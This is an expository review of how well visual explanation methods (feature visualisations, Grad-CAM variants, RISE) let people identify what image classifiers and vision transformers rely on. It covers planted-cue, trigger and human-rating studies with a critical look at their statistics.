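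If an optimised image of "cat" excites the cat unit for the same reasons as a photograph of a cat, it should also excite many of the same units in earlier layers. At each layer, the researchers ranked the units by how active they were and calculated the correlation between the rankings for two pictures. Write $s_{\text{same}}$ for the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{opt}}$ for an optimised image and photographs of its class. They reported

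$$\frac{s_{\text{opt}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other. A value of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.2 between photographs of different classes, and 0.23 between the optimised image and photographs of its class, the value is 0.1.

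Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity values were close to 0. In these layers, an optimised image of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as much as a photograph of a pizza would. They rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may have different edges and colours from a photograph, but they expected more agreement in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

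If an optimised image for a unit shows wires, that is evidence that wire-like patterns can excite the unit. But the patterns may do so through earlier units that real wires hardly affect, in which case the unit's response to the photograph of the cougar could have another cause. The optimised image may also lack an attribute that excites the unit in photographs, so an attribute's absence from the image does not show that the unit does not respond to it.

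Borowski's group found that optimised images activated units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did, which is another reason for caution. When they stopped the optimiser at the activation level the photographs reached, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable. The readable images therefore show what a unit does at activations that photographs don't reach.

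Geirhos's group also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function are generally not enough to predict its other values. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions $x$ and $x^{20}$ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.01. The proof covers neural networks in general, so there is no guarantee that an optimised image shows how a unit responds to other images, but it could still be a good guide to a particular unit. The most activating photographs have a similar weakness, since they too show only one end of the unit's range.

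The test of earlier layers covered one network and images made from noise. The accentuated photographs in *Feature Accentuation* did much better in a similar comparison. Feature attacks might fall between the two, because they keep much of the original scene but have no penalty on changes to the early layers.

Geirhos's group recommend using optimised images only alongside other evidence, such as photographs, and only to explore what a unit might respond to, not to confirm it. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs.

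### Causes that occur together

A good argument for optimised images is that they could isolate attributes that rarely appear alone in photographs. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will mostly show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. Optimisation favours a beak only if the beak raises the unit's value, so an optimised image could show feathers without everything that usually comes with them. Zimmermann's group describe this as the promise of the method in their 2023 paper, although their results favour photographs.

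The two-choice task hardly tests this promise. Its exciting photograph comes from the same end of the unit's range as the reference photographs, so it will usually show a bird too. Suppose a participant wrongly decides that the feather unit responds to birds. If 95% of the exciting photographs and 5% of the others show a bird, and the participant guesses when both photographs or neither show one, they will still choose correctly in 95% of trials. That is better than the 92% that Borowski's participants averaged with photographs. Those participants may have succeeded by noticing attributes that merely accompany the one the unit responds to.

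For the same reason, the high score for photographs does not show that people had named the features correctly. Borowski's group argue that their task is fair because people mainly want to understand how networks respond to natural pictures. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict responses to more pictures of the same kind, but less so if the aim is to find faults, because a classifier that relies on green pasture to recognise cows fails when a cow appears without it.

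The test with covered squares comes closer to checking the promise of optimised images, since hiding one part of a photograph can separate it from the rest. Participants did no better in that test with optimised images than with photographs, which counts against those who defend optimised images. But the 18 units weren't chosen for being ambiguous, and the large squares often couldn't separate neighbouring attributes. A participant who thought a unit responded to birds would also have done well whenever one square covered the bird and the other covered the sky.

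A fairer test would use units whose most activating photographs support two explanations. If those photographs show cougars and wires together, for example, they give little help in deciding which one the unit responds to. Participants would then choose whether a photograph of a cougar in open country or one of a wire fence with no animal activates the unit more. If optimised images have the advantage their defenders claim, participants who had seen them should do clearly better than those who had seen only the photographs.

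## Tests in which the right answer is known

When a viewer names a unit "wires", there is usually no known right answer to check the name against. Researchers can create one by adding a cue, such as a small tag, to one class's training pictures, training a network, and confirming that it has learned to use the cue. They then know the right name before anyone looks at a heatmap, so they can mark a viewer's answer right or wrong.

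Planting a cue also lets researchers train a second network on the same pictures without the cue, as a control, and check whether its heatmaps differ. This is rarely possible with a natural cue. For example, there is no copy of ImageNet without feeders in its hummingbird pictures.

### A tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, only the pre-puberty group had the tag.

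To test whether a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three cues.

They then made heatmaps with four methods that use gradients to give each pixel its own value: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They did not test Grad-CAM, so their results apply to it only indirectly. They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the four methods.

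| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network on tagged pictures, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Tag-reliant network against normal network, both on untagged pictures | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Blur-reliant network on blurred pictures, against a map of the blur alone | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

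Heatmaps from networks that relied on the tag marked it fairly well, and Adebayo's group found much the same for stripes. The heatmaps did far worse with the blur, but how much worse is uncertain because a second table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays. That table doesn't define its labels, but its values for the tag are close to the main ones, so a simple difference in method is unlikely to explain why the blur values differ.

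Even a perfect heatmap would have been little help in naming the blur, because it would only have covered the background. The tag is easier to name because nothing else is in its small area.

### False alarms

The second row of the table shows that an engineer who sees a highlighted tag could easily wrongly conclude that the network relies on it. Adding a tag barely affected the normal networks, yet their heatmaps often marked it almost as clearly as those of tag-reliant networks. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal networks' heatmaps matched the tag slightly better, at 0.76 against 0.71.

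One explanation is that heatmaps tend to mark anything conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats, 4,800 of dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained one set of networks with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second with it on half of each group, and a third without it.

The first set had learned to use the watermark. When shown a random dog picture and a random cat picture with the same 80–20 split, these networks gave the dog the higher dog score 92% of the time. This fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

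The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Clark's group used five methods, again without Grad-CAM. For all three sets of networks, the heatmaps gave the watermarked area about twice the picture's average importance, and gave the same area about average importance when it had no watermark. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance. Whether the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs or had seen it equally often on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps gave watermarks the most importance for networks trained without any.

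These heatmaps may still have been right about the individual pictures. The networks trained without watermarks ranked the dog higher 90% of the time on clean pictures, but only 85% when most dog pictures and few cat pictures had a watermark. So the unfamiliar watermark affected their answers, even though they had never learned to associate it with a class. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each heatmap value, which could have shown whether the watermark made "dog" more or less likely. Their result is strong evidence that a highlight doesn't prove the network learned a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the highlighted area had no effect.

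In a further experiment, the researchers reversed how they stored brightness, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same to a person, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But for two of the five methods, a watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. These two methods probably give a pixel more importance simply because its stored value is large.

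Grad-CAM multiplies by channel values rather than pixel values, but channel values can also be high wherever something stands out. It performed well in a small test in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which used a network that had learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". On pictures with the square, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on it 100% of the time, compared with 96% for a pixel-level gradient map. On pictures without the square, the hottest point still fell on the empty corner 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% for the gradient map.

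The textbook treats this as a reason to trust Grad-CAM, because the map exposes the shortcut even when the square is missing. A highlighted empty corner would make many people suspicious, but they couldn't tell from it that the network responds to a white square, because nothing in the corner is white or square.

### A cue nobody has mentioned

An engineer who already suspects that the model responds to the tag can choose pictures that contain it and make heatmaps for the class it goes with, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend. Without that suspicion, the engineer might look only at pictures without the tag, or at heatmaps for another class, and find no reason for concern.

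The third row of the table covers this situation by comparing the heatmaps of tag-reliant and normal networks on pictures without the tag. A high similarity means the heatmaps do little to reveal that a network relies on the tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which Adebayo's group count as weak, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. The group still conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the unknown tag.

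The difference may still be useless to an engineer, who normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison. Two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might also produce different heatmaps, and the published scores include no such comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. According to its subtitle, some explanations may detect unknown cues. The paper also proposes a single measure for comparing different types of explanation.

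Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to heatmaps. One, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It had trouble detecting the blur even with examples. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist or finger joints, they found no sign that the network was using a tag.

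The other alternative lists the training pictures that most influenced the network's answer. This can reveal a tag if the engineer starts with a tagged picture and notices that the listed pictures have tags too. Automatically cutting pictures into segments might help suggest concepts that nobody has thought of, but when the researchers tried this, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

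The group recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. It then showed all the participants a dog-breed classifier and asked how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Cue-reliant network, no warning | Cue-reliant network, warning |
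|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the faulty network a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, and that heatmaps didn't work even with one.

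Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the faulty network a neutral rating of 3, a point lower than they gave the normal one. People who saw only predictions rated the faulty network 4, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The heatmaps therefore seem to have caused some doubt, but not enough for most people to reject the network, which is a weak result if the purpose is to keep a faulty classifier out of use.

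The ratings are a coarse measure. Participants who had a warning and saw only predictions rated the faulty network higher, by 4 to 3. A participant who gave a low rating might have objected to something other than the cue. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, but the published medians don't show how many named the right cue.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) prevented a network from using part of each picture, so any heatmap that highlights that part must be wrong about what the network relied on. This test includes Grad-CAM, unlike those by Adebayo's and Clark's groups.

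The researchers modified VGG16, which feeds every cell of its last channel maps into a further layer with a separate weight for each cell, whereas ResNet-50 averages each map. The maps in the modified network had 14 rows, and the researchers fixed the weights for the bottom nine at zero. The top five rows still covered most of the picture, because each cell depends on a wide area of pixels. But the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, could no longer affect the answer.

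This network correctly classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation pictures, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction, so it was still a realistic classifier. The researchers tested it on pictures with two objects of the same class, one in the unseen strip and one above it. They made one set by combining ImageNet photographs and another with an image generator. For each heatmap $L$, they calculated

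$$\mu = \frac{\|L_{\text{unseen}}\|_2}{\|L\|_2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. The correct result is 0. In an extended abstract from 2025, Taimeskhanov and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| AblationCAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
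| XGradCAM | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| EigenCAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |

The measure uses squares, so Grad-CAM's score of 0.227 doesn't mean that 22.7% of the heatmap lay in the unseen strip. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224} \approx 0.49$, and EigenCAM did worse than that. If the strip and the rest of the picture each had one uniform value, a score of 0.227 would make the strip about 40% as bright as the rest. Grad-CAM therefore gave more importance to the part that the network could see, but it still gave a good deal to an object that had no effect on the answer.

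The cause is the single weight that Grad-CAM gives to each channel. Suppose a channel has two cells, with a value of 2 in the seen part and 4 in the unseen part. The class score rises by 1 for each unit of the first cell and doesn't depend on the second, so the gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and multiplies both cells by this average:

$$0.5 \times (2,\ 4) = (1,\ 2).$$

The unseen cell ends up twice as hot as the seen one. HiResCAM, the only method in the table that scored 0, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead:

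$$(1 \times 2,\ 0 \times 4) = (2,\ 0).$$

The unseen cell can have a high value because a filter applies the same weights at every position. A channel that detects dogs responds to a dog at the bottom of the picture as well as one at the top, and only the later layer discards the response to the bottom one. Grad-CAM averages the channel's importance over all positions, so it assigns importance to both dogs.

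Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of an unseen cell is above zero if the picture isn't black there. With random weights, the sum over channels is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average has to be positive. The trained network is therefore much better evidence of a practical problem.

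This problem doesn't affect Grad-CAM at the last layer of ResNet-50, where all cells of a channel have the same gradient, so HiResCAM gives the same result. It also doesn't affect the unit maps used with feature attacks. It can affect Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers of other networks and maps from the VGG networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their tests, including their doctor-and-nurse classifier. HiResCAM corrects this location error, but a highlighted cell can still contain several attributes.

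### Twelve planted triggers

An optimised image may have an advantage when nobody suspects the cue, because the optimiser doesn't need a photograph that contains it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues tested whether such images could help people find planted triggers, which are features that make a network choose a particular wrong class.

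The researchers trained 12 triggers into a standard ResNet-50. Four were small patches pasted into a picture: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Four were styles applied to the whole picture, with the look of jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. The other four were objects already in the photographs: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For example, they relabelled photographs containing forks as "cicada". They altered about one in 3,000 training pictures for each patch or style and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object.

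The patches changed the network's answer to the chosen class in 92% to 98% of validation pictures, the styles in 82% to 100%, and the objects in only 31% to 43%. Two of the patches and two of the styles each worked on only one class of picture. For example, the strawberry patch made the network label red wolves "goose".

The researchers first tested 16 heatmap methods on an easier task than finding a trigger from scratch. They supplied 100 pictures that already contained a patch and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the patch's true area. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, and five other methods did modestly better than the detector on average. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a Grad-CAM map with pixel-level gradients, was not among these six. The researchers did not test plain Grad-CAM.

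Occlusion covers one area of a picture at a time and records how much the model's score changes, so it tests reliance directly. It works well on large patches. The scoring put methods that mark fine detail at a disadvantage. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, and a heatmap that marked only a tenth of those pixels and nothing outside the patch would have a correlation of about 0.30, even though a person could easily find the patch from it.

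Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people to test the optimised images. Each person saw images from one method, or from all nine methods together, and chose each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
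| TABOR, designed to reconstruct triggers | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class score, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Class score, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Patch from an image generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Patch from a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE, snippets of photographs | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
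| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The four rows labelled "Fourier" or "CPPN" are feature visualisations. Fourier images consist of wave patterns, and CPPN images are generated by a small network. Feature attacks were not tested, but feature visualisations are the most similar methods that were. The adversarial patch method and the two generator methods optimise a patch that causes the wrong answer when pasted into other pictures. SNAFUE then searches 265,457 snippets of photographs for those that the network processes similarly to such patches.

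Styles were hard to recognise with every method. People recognised them 27% of the time with TABOR, the best method, and only 8% of the time, which is below chance, when shown the images from all nine methods. A style changes texture and colour throughout the picture, much as Adebayo's blur changed the whole background. In both tests, cues without a compact shape were the hardest to identify.

Some images misled people. With CPPN images of the class score, 97 of 100 people recognised the smiley emoji, but only one recognised the strawberry and nobody recognised elephant skin or wood grain. If 100 people guessed at random among eight options, the chance that none would be right is about two in a million, so the images must have pointed most people towards one of the wrong answers. Someone who had only those images and didn't know which trigger had been planted could have been confident in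 a wrong answer.

Feature attacks normally depict a unit in the penultimate layer, but CPPN images of ten such units led to fewer correct answers (24%) than images of the class score (37%). Casper's group suggest that a trigger activates a pattern across many units, and that images of individual units add irrelevant features.

The way they chose the ten units may also be responsible. They doubled each unit's value on ordinary validation pictures and kept the units that raised the target class's score most on average. Suppose a unit responds only to the smiley emoji and has a weight of 2 for the target class. If its average value on ordinary pictures is 0.01, doubling it adds only 0.02 to the score. A common texture unit with a weight of 0.3 and an average of 0.5 adds 0.15, so it ranks higher. This method could therefore miss the unit that would have revealed the trigger.

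No single method reached 50% across all 12 triggers, and combining all nine was not significantly better than using the best one. The test was also easier than naming a feature, because the right answer was always among the options.

### Too clean or too strange

Casper and colleagues point out that training tends to create a very strong link between a planted trigger and the network's answer, so natural faults may be much harder to find. If so, failures in these tests are more informative than successes. A heatmap that can't distinguish a network that relies on a bold hospital tag from one that ignores it is unlikely to do better with a faint natural cue.

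Yet a strong link didn't make the triggers in the survey easier to recognise. Elephant skin changed the model's answer every time, but only 4% of people identified it when they had images from all nine methods. The four objects were the weakest triggers and the easiest to recognise. The comparison isn't perfect, because people chose from words for the objects but from pictures for the patches and styles.

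*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the strength of a cue directly. The cue is a block whose colour depends on the class. It appears in 0% to 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10%, with a separate classifier for each level. As the share rises, the classifiers rely more on the block and less on the real contents of the pictures, and a good explanation should change in step with this shift. Partial reliance of this kind is closer to ordinary faults than complete reliance or none.

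The opposite objection is that planted cues are too strange. A network may handle a pasted emoji or a picture redrawn in wood grain differently from anything it learned from photographs, so a method that fails on these cues could still work on green backgrounds or wires. The results partly support this objection, because the best methods did much better with real objects than with patches or styles. The bird feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues studied avoid this problem because nobody planted that cue, but this again leaves doubt about whether the cue has been named correctly.

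Even when researchers plant a cue, they can't be completely sure what the network responds to. They know what they added to the pictures, but the network may respond to only part of it, such as the tag's brightness or sharp edges. Casper's group blurred the edges of their patches to prevent the network from learning edges alone. Adebayo's group showed that adding the tag usually changed a network's answer, but not that the network ignored the bones when the tag was present. A heatmap that marked both the tag and the bones could therefore have been accurate and still received a lower score.

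## Pointing to a feature and describing it in current vision models

Much of the evidence on how people read these pictures comes from convolutional networks, some of them more than ten years old. Many newer systems use vision transformers, whose features might be easier or harder to interpret. In May 2026, Colin and colleagues published a study of six vision transformers that tested separately whether people can tell where a feature fires and what it is. In one experiment, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words. Nobody had planted these features, so there were no known right answers, and the researchers instead scored the responses against heatmaps, pieces of photographs and other participants' responses.

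### Six networks and almost 6,000 features

Two of the networks, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from photographs with class labels. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text. All four are built at the same scale as ViT-B, so ViT-B is the fairest comparison for them.

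ViT-B holds 768 numbers for each patch of a picture. Colin's group did not study these units one by one, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each network instead. It approximates the numbers for a patch, $x$, as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i\in S} z_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are 7,680 learned directions (3,840 for ViT-S), and $S$ contains the 38 directions with the largest values $z_i$ for that patch. Each direction counts as one feature. The approximations captured 71% to 90% of the variation in the networks' values, so part of what each network computes does not appear in any feature.

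To find features that mattered for classification, the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each network and ran it on one photograph from each of 559 broad categories. For each photograph, they kept the three features that seemed to contribute most to the answer, judged by each feature's value times its gradient. The same feature was often chosen for more than one photograph, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. They excluded features that fired on more than 10% of patches, so the results do not cover the most widespread features.

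Participants saw an optimised image of the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph. The instructions warned them that the feature was not necessarily the main object and that the optimised image might look bizarre. These warnings may have prevented some answers like "Psychedelic colors", which appeared in the 2020 crowd study.

The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. Of these responses, 4,470 were descriptions and about 8,900 were clicks, or roughly 1.5 clicks per feature. The results are therefore much more informative about a network's typical feature than about any particular one.

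### Scoring a click

A click on a hot part of the heatmap should score well, but raw heat is hard to compare between features, because some maps have one small hot spot and others are warm almost everywhere. Colin and colleagues therefore took the clicked point's percentile rank $p$, the share of the map's pixels that are no hotter than that point. They also took the rank $p_\mu$ of the map's mean heat, and calculated

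$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a small hot area pulls the mean up to the 70th percentile. A click on a point at the 85th percentile then scores

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.85 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.75,$$

and a click at the 35th percentile scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.35/0.70 = 0.25$. The hottest point always scores 1.

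The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this map would average about 0.40. About 70% of them would land below the mean and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30% would average 0.75. On a map whose mean lies at the 50th percentile, random clicks would average 0.5. Features with a small hot area therefore have a lower chance score, so the formula slightly understates how well people do with them.

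People rarely click at random, however. Someone who ignores the explanation will probably click on the main object, where features that matter for classification often lie. The control experiment with uninformative references covered only the older two-choice task. Comparing click scores with those of a group that saw only the new photograph would show how much of a high score comes from understanding the feature.

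### Scoring a description

For descriptions, the researchers measured plausibility, the match between the text and the pictures. They cut a 96 by 96 pixel square around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs. CLIP, which can turn both pictures and text into vectors, then gave a vector $c_i$ for each square and a vector $t$ for the description:

$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \frac{t\cdot c_i}{\|t\|\,\|c_i\|}.$$

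Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35. Descriptions paired with squares from other features averaged 0.19.

Each square covers about 18% of the photograph. A square centred on a wire in front of a cougar would include plenty of fur, so "cougar" and "wires" could both score well. When Colin's group used whole photographs, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312. With the squares, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290 and "stingray" scored 0.261. Using squares does favour the more detailed description, but "stingray" still scored about the median for the foundation models' features, so naming the main object may be nearly enough to get a typical score.

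A correct description can also score too low on plausibility. For example, if a feature responds to the gap between two objects, CLIP may not match a good description of the gap to squares that mostly show the objects.

The other measure, agreement, compares people's descriptions of the same feature. It works like the agreement score in the crowd study, but the vectors come from a language network called MPNet. The researchers compared two or three descriptions for each of about 300 features per network. High agreement again doesn't show that a name is right, but when two people describe clearly different things, at least one of them has probably misunderstood the feature.

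### Supervised networks came out ahead

The table gives the median for each score and the average confidence. Click scores run from 0 to 100.

| Network | Learned from | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | pictures | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
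| DINOv3 | pictures | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. On clicks, it scored about 6 points higher than CLIP and DINOv3 and about 15 points higher than SigLIP and DINOv2. If the mean heat was at the 70th percentile in every case, the median click would have landed in the hottest 8% of the image for ViT-B and the hottest 17% for DINOv2.

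The differences in plausibility are small, but they are proportionally larger when scores are measured from the baseline of 0.19. ViT-B is 0.083 above it and SigLIP is 0.063 above it. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other networks that compare text and pictures. Each time, ViT-B stayed ahead of the foundation models and SigLIP stayed last, although CLIP fell from third to fifth with one of the six networks.

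Across all six networks, click scores tended to rise with plausibility and agreement, but there were exceptions. DINOv3 scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on clicks, while their plausibility scores differed by only 0.001. People could evidently locate DINOv3's features better without describing them any more plausibly.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and the networks' performance at classifying pictures, dividing them into labelled regions, or recognising which patches belong to the same object. They conclude that greater capability doesn't explain the foundation models' lower scores, but six networks are too few to establish that. Plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 with performance at dividing pictures into regions, which is a strong trade-off if it is real, but with so few networks even that missed the usual threshold for significance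 ($p = 0.072$).

### Confident descriptions of the wrong thing

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but these ranked last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin's group notes that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations. A researcher could easily come to that view after looking through the features and feeling sure of the names they gave them.

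Average confidence varied by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so DINOv2 may not make people unusually confident. But the ratings suggest that people's confidence did not fall when their descriptions got worse.

Low plausibility alone doesn't prove that a confident description was wrong, since CLIP might have failed to recognise a good one. The low agreement is stronger evidence of error because it doesn't depend on CLIP. If two people confidently give incompatible descriptions of the same feature, at least one of them must be wrong.

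When someone working alone names a feature, their certainty is a poor check on whether the name is right. A second person's description would at least reveal some of the mistakes.

### Concentrated and diffuse heatmaps

The property that best predicted the scores was locality, the degree to which a feature's heatmap concentrates its heat in a few pixels. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, Colin and colleagues used

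$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If $m$ pixels are equally hot and the rest are zero, the ratio is $\sqrt{m}$. In a map of 100 pixels, a single hot pixel gives $H = 1$, 25 hot pixels give $(10-5)/9 \approx 0.56$, and a uniform map gives 0.

The researchers averaged $H$ over each feature's nine photographs and then over a network's features. This average correlated with click scores at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82.

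Their explanation fits the naming problem well. A heatmap that marks only a beak gives the viewer something definite to describe. If the heat spreads over a bird, a branch and the leaves behind it, the viewer has to guess what those regions share. It could be a colour, a texture, an outdoor scene or nothing a person would notice. Even a concentrated heatmap can't separate attributes that occupy the same pixels.

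These correlations are based on only six networks, so their exact size means little. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with agreement is about 0.03 to 0.98. The paper calls the figures Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. But with six networks and no ties, the highest possible Spearman correlations are 1, 0.943, 0.886 and 0.829, so 0.91 and 0.99 are probably ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which one extreme network can strongly influence.

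The researchers compared nine properties, including locality, with the three scores. One or two of the 27 correlations would be expected to look significant by chance. The correlation of 0.99 is too strong to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't show that locality is the cause. The two supervised networks have the highest plausibility, so they must also be among the most local, and anything else that supervised training changes would follow much the same pattern. A second property, how closely a network matches people's judgements of broad similarity between things, had correlations of about 0.85 with all three scores on one dataset.

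People located DINOv3's features better than DINOv2's, which is a hint about the cause because DINOv3's training was designed to promote local features. But the two networks differ in other ways, and the gain in plausibility was negligible. Training the same network with and without the part that promotes locality would be a much better test.

The measure also doesn't account for where the hot pixels are, so 25 pixels score the same whether they are clumped together or scattered across the picture. To check whether clumping matters, Colin's group measured how much each heatmap's file shrinks when compressed, since clumps compress better than scattered dots. More compressible heatmaps tended to score higher on all three measures, but the relation was significant only for agreement. The evidence is therefore stronger for heatmaps with few hot pixels than for heatmaps with a single compact spot.

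### A heatmap as the answer key

All the heatmaps came from RISE, which covers random parts of a photograph many times and records how the feature's value changes. People might do worse with Grad-CAM or a unit map, because both are limited to a coarse grid and RISE is not. A RISE heatmap also shows which parts of the photograph the feature's value depends on, which may not be where the value is high. In a transformer, the numbers for one patch can depend on the whole picture, so covering a distant object may change a feature that fires elsewhere.

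The study used RISE maps to explain a feature and then used another RISE map to score the click. If RISE tends to highlight heads whatever the feature is, participants could learn this from the nine examples and get a high score by clicking on the head in the new photograph, without learning about the feature.

Locality depends on the same RISE maps. A noisy map looks diffuse and is also a poor standard for scoring clicks, which could produce part of the correlation between locality and click scores. The squares used for plausibility were also centred on the hottest points in the RISE maps, although scoring whole photographs changed only the order of the two supervised networks. Agreement is calculated without heatmaps, so its correlation of 0.82 is the least likely to be affected by this problem.

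Colin and colleagues checked the answer key by rescoring the same clicks with HSIC, another method that works by disturbing parts of the picture.

| Network | Clicks, RISE | Clicks, HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

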